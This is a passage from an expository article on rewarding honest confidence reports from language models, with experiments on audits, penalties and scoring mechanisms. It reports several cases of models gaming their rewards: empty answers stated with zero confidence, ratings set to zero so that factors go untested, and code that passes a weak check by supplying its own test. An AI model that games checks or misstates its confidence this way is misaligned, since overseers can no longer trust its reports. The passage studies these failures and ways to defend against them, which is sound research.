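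Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. The model reasoned, answered, discussed what could be wrong with its answer and stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

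The table compares correctness plus Brier with several alternatives. The last column averages six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model trained to supply the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
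| Correctness, then Brier alone on the whole output | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness, then Brier on the discussion and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding the model for correctness alone made its calibration on other tasks worse than before training, as expected, because that reward never penalises a confident guess. Adding the Brier term reversed this. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower on HotpotQA than with the correctness reward alone, but slightly higher on the other tasks (56.2% versus 53.9%). The model trained on the Brier score alone learned to exploit the reward by giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made its calibration perfect.

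Calibration transferred only partly to new tasks, where the error was 0.21. That is less than half the error of the model trained for correctness, but seven times the error on HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues asked the model the same question repeatedly, it sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. When they trained on mathematics instead, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks, but accuracy on those other tasks was 1.6 points lower than with the correctness reward. Results also varied by model, and with Qwen3-8B the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

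Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written discussion of doubts. Asking the model trained for correctness to write such a discussion lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the discussion.

### Training only the stated confidence

A designer can also block the exploit by using the scoring reward to train only the stated confidence, not the choice of answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model generate an answer first, then treated that answer as part of the question. The model then only had to state a confidence from 0 to 10, and it earned the logarithmic score for that number. Because the answer was already fixed, the model could not raise its reward by choosing a wrong one. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers treated reports of 0 and 10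 as slightly less extreme.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did without trial and error. When a language model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. The training program computes the Brier penalty for every number from 0% to 100%, weights each penalty by the model's probability of writing that number, and adjusts the network to lower the total:

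loss = Σ (probability of writing i%) × (y − i/100)²

Here y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Li and colleagues proved that the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. The method needed only 2,000 questions and four minutes of training on four graphics processors.

Both groups tested versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, before and after calibration training.

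| Method | Test | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Doubt* | TriviaQA (training task) | 63.1%, 63.1% | 0.35, 0.02 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | MedQA (medical exams) | 50.7%, 51.6% | 0.45, 0.11 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | CommonsenseQA | 68.6%, 71.6% | 0.28, 0.29 |
| *ConfTuner* | HotpotQA (training task) | 36.2%, 33.2% | 0.48, 0.04 |
| *ConfTuner* | TriviaQA | 74.4%, 72.0% | 0.19, 0.04 |
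| *ConfTuner* | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.7%, 78.5% | 0.19, 0.13 |
| *ConfTuner* | StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 71.1%, 66.8% | 0.15, 0.14 |
| *ConfTuner* | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 37.3%, 37.0% | 0.38, 0.20 |

Calibration improved greatly on the training tasks and unevenly elsewhere. Accuracy fell on all five tests, including by 4.4 points on StrategyQA, though Li and colleagues describe it as comparable after training. Training the confidence changes the same network that produces the answers, so the answers can change even though the training doesn't reward changing them. *ConfTuner* was also much less effective on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.63 to 0.42.

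*ConfTuner* also improved calibration when the model expressed its uncertainty in words instead of percentages. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama to do this, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o then estimated the confidence each phrase implied. The average calibration error across the five tests was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.11 for the trained model's percentages.

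Damani and colleagues' table gives the fairest comparison of the two ways to block the exploit because it holds the model and data fixed. Scoring only the discussion and confidence preserved accuracy as well as the combined reward did, but gave a somewhat higher calibration error. The researchers suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point for learning calibration.

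### Which rewards are safe, and where the exploit appeared

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extended the theory to rewards whose bonus for correctness varies with the stated confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated probability q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They proved that a reward never favours deliberate errors, and always makes honest confidence at least as good as any other, exactly when

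- the pair f and g forms a proper scoring rule, and
- f is at least as large as g at the lowest confidence.

The proof differentiates the honest speaker's expected reward, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), with respect to p, its chance of being right. For a proper rule, the derivative is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel. Properness also means that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases. So if a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it does so at every confidence, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

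Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward can be built from a simple quiz, taken from Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Now imagine many such quizzes with different values of t, where the model answers every quiz whose t is no higher than its stated confidence. If the model overstates its confidence, it answers quizzes where it loses points on average, and if it understates its confidence, it misses quizzes where it would gain. Correctness plus Brier is the total over these quizzes when each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t). Every other safe reward uses different weights, sometimes with fixed amounts added.

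Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with safe and unsafe rewards. The table gives accuracy on the easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and on the easy questions from DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Reward | Deliberate error pays when the chance of being right is below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
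| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness plus Brier | never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 0.5 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 0.65 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Brier alone or logarithmic alone | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The HotpotQA results match the theory. Doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the model more often had a low chance of being right. Some models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. On DeepMath, both unsafe combinations lost almost all their accuracy.

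Unsafe rewards did not always cause problems. On an easier set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. Damani and colleagues had earlier found the exploit in a toy guessing game, where a model trained with correctness plus the logarithmic score always declined to guess. Their HotpotQA model trained with the same reward still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, and they saw no sign of the exploit. But the test questions included both relevant paragraphs, so the test could have missed deliberate errors on the harder questions used in training.

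A logarithmic reward can be safe in practice if its weight is small. Tan and colleagues let their models state only 101 levels of confidence, with the lowest counted as 1/202. With a weight of about 0.19 on the logarithmic score, deliberate errors no longer increased the reward at any of these levels, and accuracy stayed close to that of models trained with the correctness reward.

A safe reward can still damage accuracy for other reasons. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so it penalizes overstatement more than understatement. Models trained with rewards of this kind tended to be less overconfident, which may appeal to designers who worry most about exaggeration. But on the easy DeepMath questions, this reward reduced accuracy from 53.1% to 33.1%. The theorem identifies the policy that maximizes reward, which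 training doesn't always find.

The harm from the exploit depends on what the listener needs. "Unknown" with confidence 0 misleads nobody, and in medicine it may be better than a guess. Tan and colleagues describe how to adjust a safe reward so that a model declines to answer below a threshold the designer chooses. The danger is that a designer sets this threshold by accident. A model with a 60% chance of naming the right site would then withhold information the listener could have used, and a designer who looked only at calibration would see an improvement.

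### What a calibrated report leaves out

A calibrated report can be too vague to use. Each of the three scouts below is perfectly calibrated and, as before, 30% of sites are good. The listener visits a site when the stated probability is at least 0.5.

| Scout | Probabilities it states | Average Brier penalty | Listener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall rate | 0.3 at every site | 0.21 | 0 |
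| Has an instrument that is right 80% of the time | 0.63 or 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| Knows which sites are good | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The Brier score separates the three because it also rewards sharpness, meaning probabilities near 0 or 1 when the evidence allows. Gneiting makes this point about scoring rules in general. A scout that knows which sites are good loses 0.21 per site by reporting the overall rate instead, so a proper score discourages deliberate vagueness. Calibration error can be misleading as the only test because it doesn't penalize that vagueness.

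Damani and colleagues' model trained for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly every question in every dataset. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it happened to be right about 90% of the time there. By contrast, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training left calibration error on CommonsenseQA almost unchanged but made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, rose from about 54% to about 64%, where random guessing would give 50%.

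One answer with one probability also leaves out the alternatives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give several answers to each question, with a confidence for each. The reward was one point for each right answer, minus the average Brier penalty. On a medical task with three diagnoses per patient, the model scored 0.77 on the paper's measure of how well it covered the plausible diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its first diagnosis was right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%.

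A dishonest speaker and a mistaken one can also receive the same score. Suppose a faulty instrument leads a scout to believe that each site has a 0.9 probability of being good, when only 30% of them are. Its sincere reports incur an average Brier penalty of 0.57, the same as those of a scout that believes the probability is 0.3 but reports 0.9. Training pushes both towards reporting 0.3. This helps the listener, but the training rewards accuracy, and it encourages sincerity only because a speaker has no better report to give than its best estimate.

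A model can learn to state accurate probabilities without reporting its own beliefs. Li and colleagues trained Llama to state a confidence for answers written by GPT-4o. Llama's average calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. Llama was predicting when GPT-4o would be wrong without access to what GPT-4o believed. A model scored on its own answers could likewise learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, and base its stated confidence on that instead of on what it believes about the particular question.

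A model rewarded by a proper scoring rule learns to predict the marker's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers during training by exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. A model trained this way should learn to state lower confidence when it is unsure of the expected wording. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that marking errors can distort the confidence a model learns to state. In their experiments, as in the others described here, every answer could be marked because the questions came with solutions. A designer who has to send an inspector to each site may afford only a few checks.

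## Random audits and penalties for false reports

A designer who can't check every report can audit a few at random and punish each detected lie heavily enough to make up for the lies that go undetected. Tax offices deter false returns this way. The penalty can be a deduction from a training reward, a fine or the loss of future trust.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an inspector checks some of the sites that the scout reports as good, and the designer doesn't otherwise learn how the visits turn out. The scout pays a penalty whenever a check shows that its report was false, but it keeps the reward for the visit. On average, a lie then earns the gain from lying minus the audit probability times the penalty, so honesty is the better choice when

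audit probability × penalty > gain from lying

A scout gains 1 by falsely reporting "good", so if 10% of reports are audited, the penalty must be above 10 to make lying unprofitable. If a detected lie also costs the scout its reward for the visit, a penalty above 9 is enough, because the scout keeps its gain only 90% of the time.

| Share of "good" reports audited | Penalty must exceed, if the scout keeps its reward | Penalty must exceed, if it forfeits the reward | Audits per 1,000 sites once the scout is honest |
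|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 300 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 3 |

A scout that always maximizes its expected reward will lie at every bad site if the penalty is just below a threshold, and at none if it is just above. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how much such a threshold can matter. An authority pays 1 to applicants who claim to be of a low type and 2 to those who claim to be of a high type. Half the applicants are of each type, and a low-type applicant caught claiming to be high loses 4. Lying earns a low-type applicant 2 − 4 × (audit probability) on average, compared with 1 for honesty, so honesty earns more when the authority audits more than a quarter of the high claims. The authority's net benefit per applicant rises from about 0.25 just below that rate to about 1.88 just above it.

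The designer also has to keep auditing after the lies stop. Audits of an honest scout find no lies, so the designer is tempted to save resources by stopping them, and a scout that expects this has no reason to be honest. Studies of audits usually avoid the problem by assuming that the designer announces the audit rule in advance and follows it. A training program can easily meet this assumption because the rule is part of its code.

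### The trouble with large penalties

Setting the penalty far above the threshold works only if the scout never makes a mistake. In the earlier example, where the scout's instrument is right 80% of the time, the site is bad 37% of the time when the instrument reads "good" and 90% of the time when it reads "bad". With a 10% audit rate, the penalty must exceed about 11 to stop the scout from saying "good" after a "bad" reading. But if it exceeds about 27, the expected penalty for even a sincere "good" is greater than the value of the visit to the scout. The scout then never says "good", and the listener learns nothing. A less accurate instrument narrows the range between these limits.

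Mistakes by the inspector have similar effects. If an inspector sometimes judges good sites to be bad, honest scouts are penalized too, and if it misses some bad sites, the penalty has to be larger to deter lying. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2018) gives the example of a GPS logger that checks where people say they are. The logger catches a lie only if the stated position differs from its reading by more than the measurement error, so small lies can go undetected however large the penalty is.

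Ferraioli and Ventre also calculate how large fines must be when very few agents are checked. They want honesty to be best for each agent even if the agent doesn't reason about what the others will do, so the fines have to cover the largest gain any outcome could bring. With 1,000 agents and an average of ten checks, each fine must be 100 times that gain. They doubt that anyone could enforce fines of this size.

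A fine is easy to enforce in a training program because it is only a number, but the agent still has to learn from it. With a 10% audit rate and a penalty of 11, a lie at a bad site earns 1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. This averages −0.1, which is worse than the 0 that honesty earns, but a scout needs a lot of experience to discover this. About 35% of scouts would tell their first ten lies without being caught. Even after 100 lies, a scout's average reward from lying would typically be off from the true average by 0.33, more than three times the 0.1 difference it has to detect.

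A scout that learns from a table can also alternate between lying and honesty. Suppose its learning rate is 0.1 and it has come to value lying at 1 after a run of undetected lies. One detected lie cuts that estimate to −0.1, and the scout switches to honesty. But if it then tries another lie and isn't caught, the estimate rises to 0.01 and it resumes lying.

### Dividing a score by its chance of being checked

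Inverse-propensity weighting is a general way to make a few checks stand in for many. A report that nobody checks scores 0, and a report that somebody checks receives

weighted score = ordinary score / probability of a check

If each report has a 10% chance of being checked, the scout receives ten times the ordinary score one time in ten, so its average score is the same as if every report were checked. For example, the scout's penalty of just over 10 is the penalty that would be enough under full checking, just over 1, divided by 0.1.

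Dividing each score by the probability of a check matters when some reports are more likely to be checked than others. If every report has the same chance, the division changes only the size of the scores, not which report scores best. Suppose a scout believes that a site has a 0.5 probability of being good, and the inspector checks each report with a probability equal to the number the scout states. When checked, an honest report of 0.5 has an average Brier penalty of 0.25, and a report of 0.2 has one of 0.34. But the inspector checks the honest report 50% of the time and the other only 20%, so without the division their average penalties are 0.13 and 0.07, and the false report scores better. Dividing by the probability of a check restores the averages to 0.25 and 0.34, which makes the honest report best again.

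The weighting makes scores noisier. A penalty that is always 1 under full checking becomes 10 or 0 when the inspector checks 10% of reports, with a standard deviation of 3. At 1%, it becomes 100 or 0, with a standard deviation of almost 10. Weighting can't help with a report that has no chance of being checked, because its score is always 0.

### Whom to audit

When many agents report at once, a designer with a limited number of audits has to choose among them. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study a public agency that scores applicants partly on what they say about themselves and gives a benefit worth 1 to everyone whose score reaches a threshold. An applicant caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fine, so

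gain from lying = 1 − (1 + fine) × audit probability

Estornell and colleagues proved that a simple audit policy minimizes the most an applicant can gain by lying. The agency doesn't audit applicants who would have qualified whatever they reported, always audits reports that can't be true, and audits everyone else above the threshold with equal probability. Every lie that gets an applicant over the threshold is worth the same, so if the agency audited one kind less than the others, liars would choose that kind.

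The problem is harder when the agency has a fixed number of places and gives them to the highest scorers, because an applicant's gain from lying then depends on everyone else's score. Finding the best audit policy is computationally intractable in general, but auditing all the successful applicants with equal probability performs within a known margin of the best policy.

In these results, a policy is successful if honesty is best for each applicant when all the others are honest. That condition isn't always enough to prevent lying. Suppose there are ten scouts at ten different sites, the designer can audit one of those who say "good", and a detected lie forfeits the reward and incurs a fine. If the other nine scouts are honest, a false "good" has about a 32% chance of being audited, and a fine above 2.1 deters it. But if all ten say "good", each has only a 10% chance of being audited, and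 the fine would have to exceed 9. With a fine of 3, the scouts might all be honest or all lie, and in either case none would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

Das and colleagues assume that the agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the designer, and that the designer can buy any number of audits at a fixed cost each. The designer can set the audit probability for each kind of report in advance (a fixed policy) or after counting the reports (an adaptive policy). An adaptive policy lets the designer threaten to audit everyone if far more than 30% of the scouts say "good".

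Das and colleagues proved that the best fixed audit policy does as well as the best adaptive one if there are so many agents that no single report affects the totals, and if penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. Each agent responds only to the audit probabilities it ends up facing, and a fixed policy could have set those probabilities from the start.

If some lies earn more than others, the designer has to audit the higher-reward claims more often. Suppose the possible claims earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and a liar who is caught loses the reward and a further 1.5. To keep the expected return from any lie at or below 1, the designer must audit 29% of the claims that earn 2 and 44% of those that earn 3. Nobody gains by falsely making the lowest claim, so the designer doesn't need to audit those claims.

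Audits that keep everyone honest may cost more than they save. In one of Das and colleagues' simulations, almost everyone truly belonged to the highest-paid type, and the designer did better to let the rest lie than to pay for the audits that would stop them. Larger penalties reduce spending on audits, since doubling the penalty lets the designer halve the audit rate without changing anyone's behaviour. But this assumes that an audit always finds the truth, and Das and colleagues leave noisy audits to future work.

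### When the report decides whether it is checked

The scout has nothing to gain from a false "bad" report, so the inspector can leave "bad" reports unchecked. Honest scouts also lose nothing when an accurate inspector checks them. Under these conditions, it is safe to choose whom to audit based on their reports. This can fail when honest speakers lose something by being checked.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* with models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the question influenced the answer. If the question asks which of two candidates a manager is more likely to hire, the factors include the candidates' identities, their experience and the job's requirements. A verifier tests a factor by trying three replacements, such as changing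 a candidate's race and gender, and checking whether each one changes the answer. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and the share of replacements that changed the answer.

Each replacement requires another query to the model, so testing every factor would take too many queries. If the verifier instead tests factors in proportion to their ratings, to focus on those the model rates as important, the model can avoid penalties by rating every factor 0, because it is then never tested. Accurate ratings still incur penalties, because three trials give only a rough measurement. For example, if a factor changes the answer half the time, an accurate rating of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of 0.083 when the verifier tests it.

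The table shows the average penalty when there are two such factors and the verifier can test one. Under the mixed rules, the verifier sets aside part of its budget for tests that don't depend on the ratings.

| How the verifier chooses what to test | Honest ratings | All ratings 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10% of the budget ignores the ratings | 0.083 | 0.033 |
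| 50% of the budget ignores the ratings | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| All of the budget ignores the ratings | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of factors in questions about hiring and similar social situations, school mathematics, general knowledge and multi-step reasoning. They then calculated which ratings would earn a purely self-interested agent the most. When the ratings determined which factors were tested, this simulated agent lowered its ratings of 36.9% of the factors to zero. When the tests were chosen independently of the ratings, it rated every factor truthfully. Making 10% of the tests independent made about 98% of the ratings truthful, without extra testing. Two other proper scoring rules gave similar results, so the problem was how the tests were chosen, not the scoring formula.

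A 10% share is not always enough. In the table's example, it still leaves suppression more advantageous than honesty, and Zhang and colleagues' formula requires a share above 25%. The 10% share probably worked better in the simulation because many of the factors changed the answer either always or never, so there was no measurement noise for suppression to avoid. More trials per factor also lower the required share, to about 9% in the example with ten trials instead of three.

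Rewarding the model for each tested factor that it reports as important doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues added such a bonus, the simulated agent started to report that factors with no influence had some, typically rating them about 0.39. Inverse-propensity weighting would remove the advantage of a low rating but not of a rating of exactly 0, because a factor rated 0 is never tested when the ratings determine the chance of a test. The verifier therefore needs to run some tests that don't depend on the ratings, whatever formula it uses.

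Zhang and colleagues described the audit rule to five commercial language models and asked them to choose from a list of possible ratings. When the list also gave the expected reward for each choice, the models almost always suppressed everything under the proportional rule and chose truthful ratings under the independent rule. Without those figures, they chose truthful ratings much less often, and their choices depended only weakly on the rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their choices shifted in the predicted direction, most clearly for the two strongest models.

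These results show that the models will follow an incentive that someone has worked out for them, but they give little evidence that the models would find the loophole unaided. They also don't show what training would do, because Zhang and colleagues only prompted the models. A model trained with reinforcement learning can find a loophole by trial and error, without reasoning about it.

### Limited audits during training

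Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested audits in reinforcement learning. Their models wrote programs rather than messages, but submitting a program amounts to an implicit claim that it solves the problem, which can be false. In one task, based on problems from the programming site LeetCode, a check that used few resources ran a test function that the submitted answer could supply for itself, so a model could pass without solving the problem. A more resource-intensive check ran the real tests.

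Li and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter model that already cheated in about a quarter of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps. The program could run the real tests on only a third of the answers that had passed the quick check. A passing answer earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a detected cheat −2.5. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, here 16, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

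| Which passing answers the program audited | Share of answers that cheated in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual answers, at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups, at random | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups, those with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

Across three training runs, random audits did little or nothing to reduce cheating, while targeted audits almost eliminated it within about ten steps in every run and used about half as many real tests.

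The basic audit condition explains why the random audits failed. Cheating earned a reward 3 higher than an ordinary failure, and detection lowered the reward by 6. With one answer in three audited, detection lowered the average reward for cheating by 2, which was less than the gain of 3. For random audits to remove the incentive to cheat, the reward for a detected cheat would have had to be below about −5.6. The experiment therefore shows that these random audits were too light, but it doesn't show that random audits can't work.

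Targeting audits helped because GRPO reinforces some cheats more than others. If only one answer in a group of 16 passes, it scores far above the group's average and gets a reinforcement of 3.75. If four pass, each gets 1.68, and if twelve pass, each gets 0.56. Audits therefore have the most effect where few answers passed, because they reverse the strongest reinforcement. Those groups also contained more cheats. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of targeted audits found one, compared with 44% to 46% of audits of random groups. This resembles Das and colleagues' advice to concentrate audits on the most profitable lies.

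The penalty still had to be large enough. When a detected cheat earned the same 0.5 as an ordinary failure, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%. Cheating spread to groups where most answers passed, which the audits did not cover. When a detected cheat earned −2.5 instead, the same audits reduced cheating to 0.04%.

A heavy penalty couldn't make up for very few audits. When the program could audit only 10% of passing answers, cheating ended at 40% to 45% even with targeted audits. Lowering the reward for a detected cheat to −11.5 cut cheating to 2% by about the middle of the run, but cheating rose back to 10% by the end. When training resumed, it reached 45% within ten steps.

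Li and colleagues also tried inverse-propensity weighting, in a task called Countdown-Code. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could cheat by rewriting the target. A pass earned 1.2, and under full checking a detected cheat would have earned −0.8, a drop of 2. With 28% of passing answers audited at random, the weighting turned this into

1.2 − 2 / 0.28 = −5.94

This satisfies the audit condition, and cheating under random audits was now below 1% at the end of every run. But the models' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted audits on the same budget. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the noise the weighting adds. A model trained with every passing answer audited did about as well as one trained with targeted audits, so the full-audit penalties the weighting imitates don't seem to have been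 the cause.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the weighting. Many versions divide an answer's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores, and one very large penalty also increases that spread. In a group of eight, a single detected cheat then can't score below about −2.5, however large its penalty. The other answers, including any cheats that escaped the audit, each get up to +0.35. When Li and colleagues used this version with weighted audits, cheating ended at 19% in the one run they tried.

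The experiments used small models on two tasks, with short training runs that began after cheating had appeared. They also relied on a resource-intensive check that was always right. If the check failed to detect some kinds of cheating, audits would train the model to cheat in those ways.

### Claims that nobody tests

So far, the scout's designer has had to pay an inspector. If the designer can see how the listener's visits turn out, no inspector is needed, because every false "good" that leads to a visit is discovered. A penalty just above 1 then keeps the original scout honest.

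This method doesn't reveal a false "bad" report, because nobody visits the site. The original scout has no reason to send one, but a scout that earns 1 whenever the listener stays away would report every site as bad. The listener would never visit, so the designer would never observe an outcome, and the scout's record would show no false reports.

Honest scouts can have the same problem. Suppose a scout's instrument misreads nine in ten good sites as bad but never misreads a bad site. Every visit succeeds, so its reports look perfect, but the listener averages 0.03 per site instead of 0.3. Training on those outcomes can't correct the instrument, because all the mistakes are at sites that nobody visited. Heavy penalties for a wrong "good" make this worse by teaching the scout to say "bad" when unsure, which would look like an improvement to a designer who counts only detected errors.

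The remedy is to test some "bad" reports as well, either by sending an inspector or by having the listener visit a few of those sites at random. If the listener visits 5% of the sites reported bad, a scout that wants the listener to stay away loses its reward on each visit, and a penalty above 19 for a false report is enough to make that scout honest. These visits then all go to bad sites and reduce the listener's average payoff by 0.035 per site, out of the 0.3 that honest reports are worth.

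## Scoring reports that also decide who is chosen or what is done

A proper scoring rule gives the speaker the highest expected reward for honesty when the score is all it can gain. But the scout also receives a reward of 1 if the listener visits the site, and the listener visits whenever the stated probability that the site is good is at least 0.5. Suppose the scout believes this probability is 0.4. Stating 0.5 instead adds only 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty and brings a visit. The designer can multiply the score by a weight, but the weight must exceed 100 before honesty gives the scout a higher expected reward. If the scout believes the probability is 0.49, the weight must exceed 10,000.

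### Small lies near a cutoff

In general, a speaker just below a cutoff gains by overstating its belief when

gain from crossing > weight × (distance to the cutoff)²

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that, for any finite weight on the Brier score, some belief is close enough to the cutoff to make a lie worthwhile. Using the logarithmic score instead only halves the weights needed in the scout's case, to about 50 and 5,000.

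These lies do limited harm to a single listener. With a weight of 100, only scouts whose belief is between 0.4 and 0.5 overstate it, so a visit caused by a lie lowers the listener's payoff by at most 0.2 on average. A listener that knows the weight and the scout's gain can do better by raising its cutoff to 0.6. Stating 0.6 is then worthwhile only for scouts whose belief is at least 0.5, so the listener visits the right sites, though some of the probabilities it hears are exaggerated.

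That correction is harder when several speakers compete for a few places, because the cutoff is then whatever the last successful rival reported. Systems built from several language models often work this way. Each model submits a piece of evidence or a draft answer with a stated confidence, and a coordinating program passes on those with the highest stated confidence.

### Repaying the gain

The designer can instead cancel the expert's gain from the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely enough, in a private banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. The mayor can pay the forecaster by a proper scoring rule and, if the ceremony moves indoors, deduct what the hall's business is worth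 to the forecaster. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that keeps such an expert honest is a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's cutoff in advance, only that the mayor will make the deduction.

For the scout, this means subtracting 1 for each visit, after which any positive weight on a proper score makes honesty strictly better.

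The designer has to know how much the expert gains from the decision. Boutilier shows that if the designer can place each of the expert's benefits only within a range of width δ, the expert can gain up to 2δ by misreporting. Suppose a visit is worth 1 to the scout and the designer deducts 0.95 for it. If the Brier score has a weight of 1, the remaining 0.05 is enough to make a scout report 0.5 when its actual belief is between about 0.28 and 0.5. An expert that can refuse may also need extra payment to take part, but an agent being trained by the designer doesn't.

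### Audited pivot scoring

Zhou and colleagues extend Boutilier's rule to agents that compete for places. They call their version the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. Each agent keeps the benefit of selection and also receives a payment with four parts:

payment = − benefit of selection − loss to displaced agents + audited outcome credit + weight × audited proper score

The first part repays the benefit, as in Boutilier's rule. The second is a charge called the Clarke pivot, which is zero for an agent that displaces nobody. The platform uses the other agents' reported probabilities and the value of each place to work out the best total they could have reached without this agent, then subtracts the total they reach with it.

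The outcome credit is the value of the agent's place if an audit finds its contribution good, and zero if the contribution is bad or the platform did not select it. The last part scores the stated probability against the audited outcome. The platform audits only some contributions, including ones it did not select, and divides both the outcome credit and the last part by the probability of an audit.

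The table shows a case with two agents and one place, which is worth 1. Agent A believes its contribution has a 0.4 probability of being good, and agent B reports 0.5. A gains 1 if it is selected, and the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty.

| A's expected reward | A reports 0.4, B gets the place | A reports 0.6, A gets the place |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 1 |
| Repayment of the benefit | 0 | −1 |
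| Charge for displacing B | 0 | −0.5 |
| Outcome credit | 0 | 0.4 |
| Proper score | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Total | 0.76 | 0.62 |

By lying, A would gain 0.96 under the plain Brier score, lose 0.04 with the repayment added, and lose 0.14 under the full mechanism. The extra 0.10 is the difference between B's chance of being good and A's, which is what the platform loses by choosing A. If A believed its own chance was 0.7, being selected would earn it a credit of 0.7 for a charge of 0.5, so it would want to be selected and could achieve that by reporting honestly. The charge depends on B's report and not on A's, much as the winner of a second-price auction pays the runner-up's bid.

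Zhou and colleagues prove that, whatever the other agents report, an agent's expected reward is highest only when it reports its own belief. A report that differs from its belief by d lowers that expected reward by at least the weight times d². The proof uses the fact that the outcome credit minus the charge equals the total expected value of all the places, less an amount the agent can't affect. That total is calculated from the agent's belief about its own contribution and the others' reports about theirs. The platform chooses the allocation that maximises the same total with the agent's report in place of its belief, so an agent that reports its belief gets the allocation that is best for it.

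The proper score breaks ties. Without it, A could report anything below 0.5 and not change who gets the place. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent whose belief was 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 with no loss.

The theorem assumes that the platform knows the benefit of selection exactly, that reports do not affect who gets audited, and that agents care only about their average reward in the current round. It doesn't cover agents that collude. It also assumes that each agent's contribution is fixed before it states a probability. Without that assumption, the reward could encourage deliberate errors, as a Brier reward can. If A could choose its contribution, it could submit one it knew was worthless, report 0 and earn 1 instead of 0.76. Zhou and colleagues leave this to future work.

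### Experiments with prompted models

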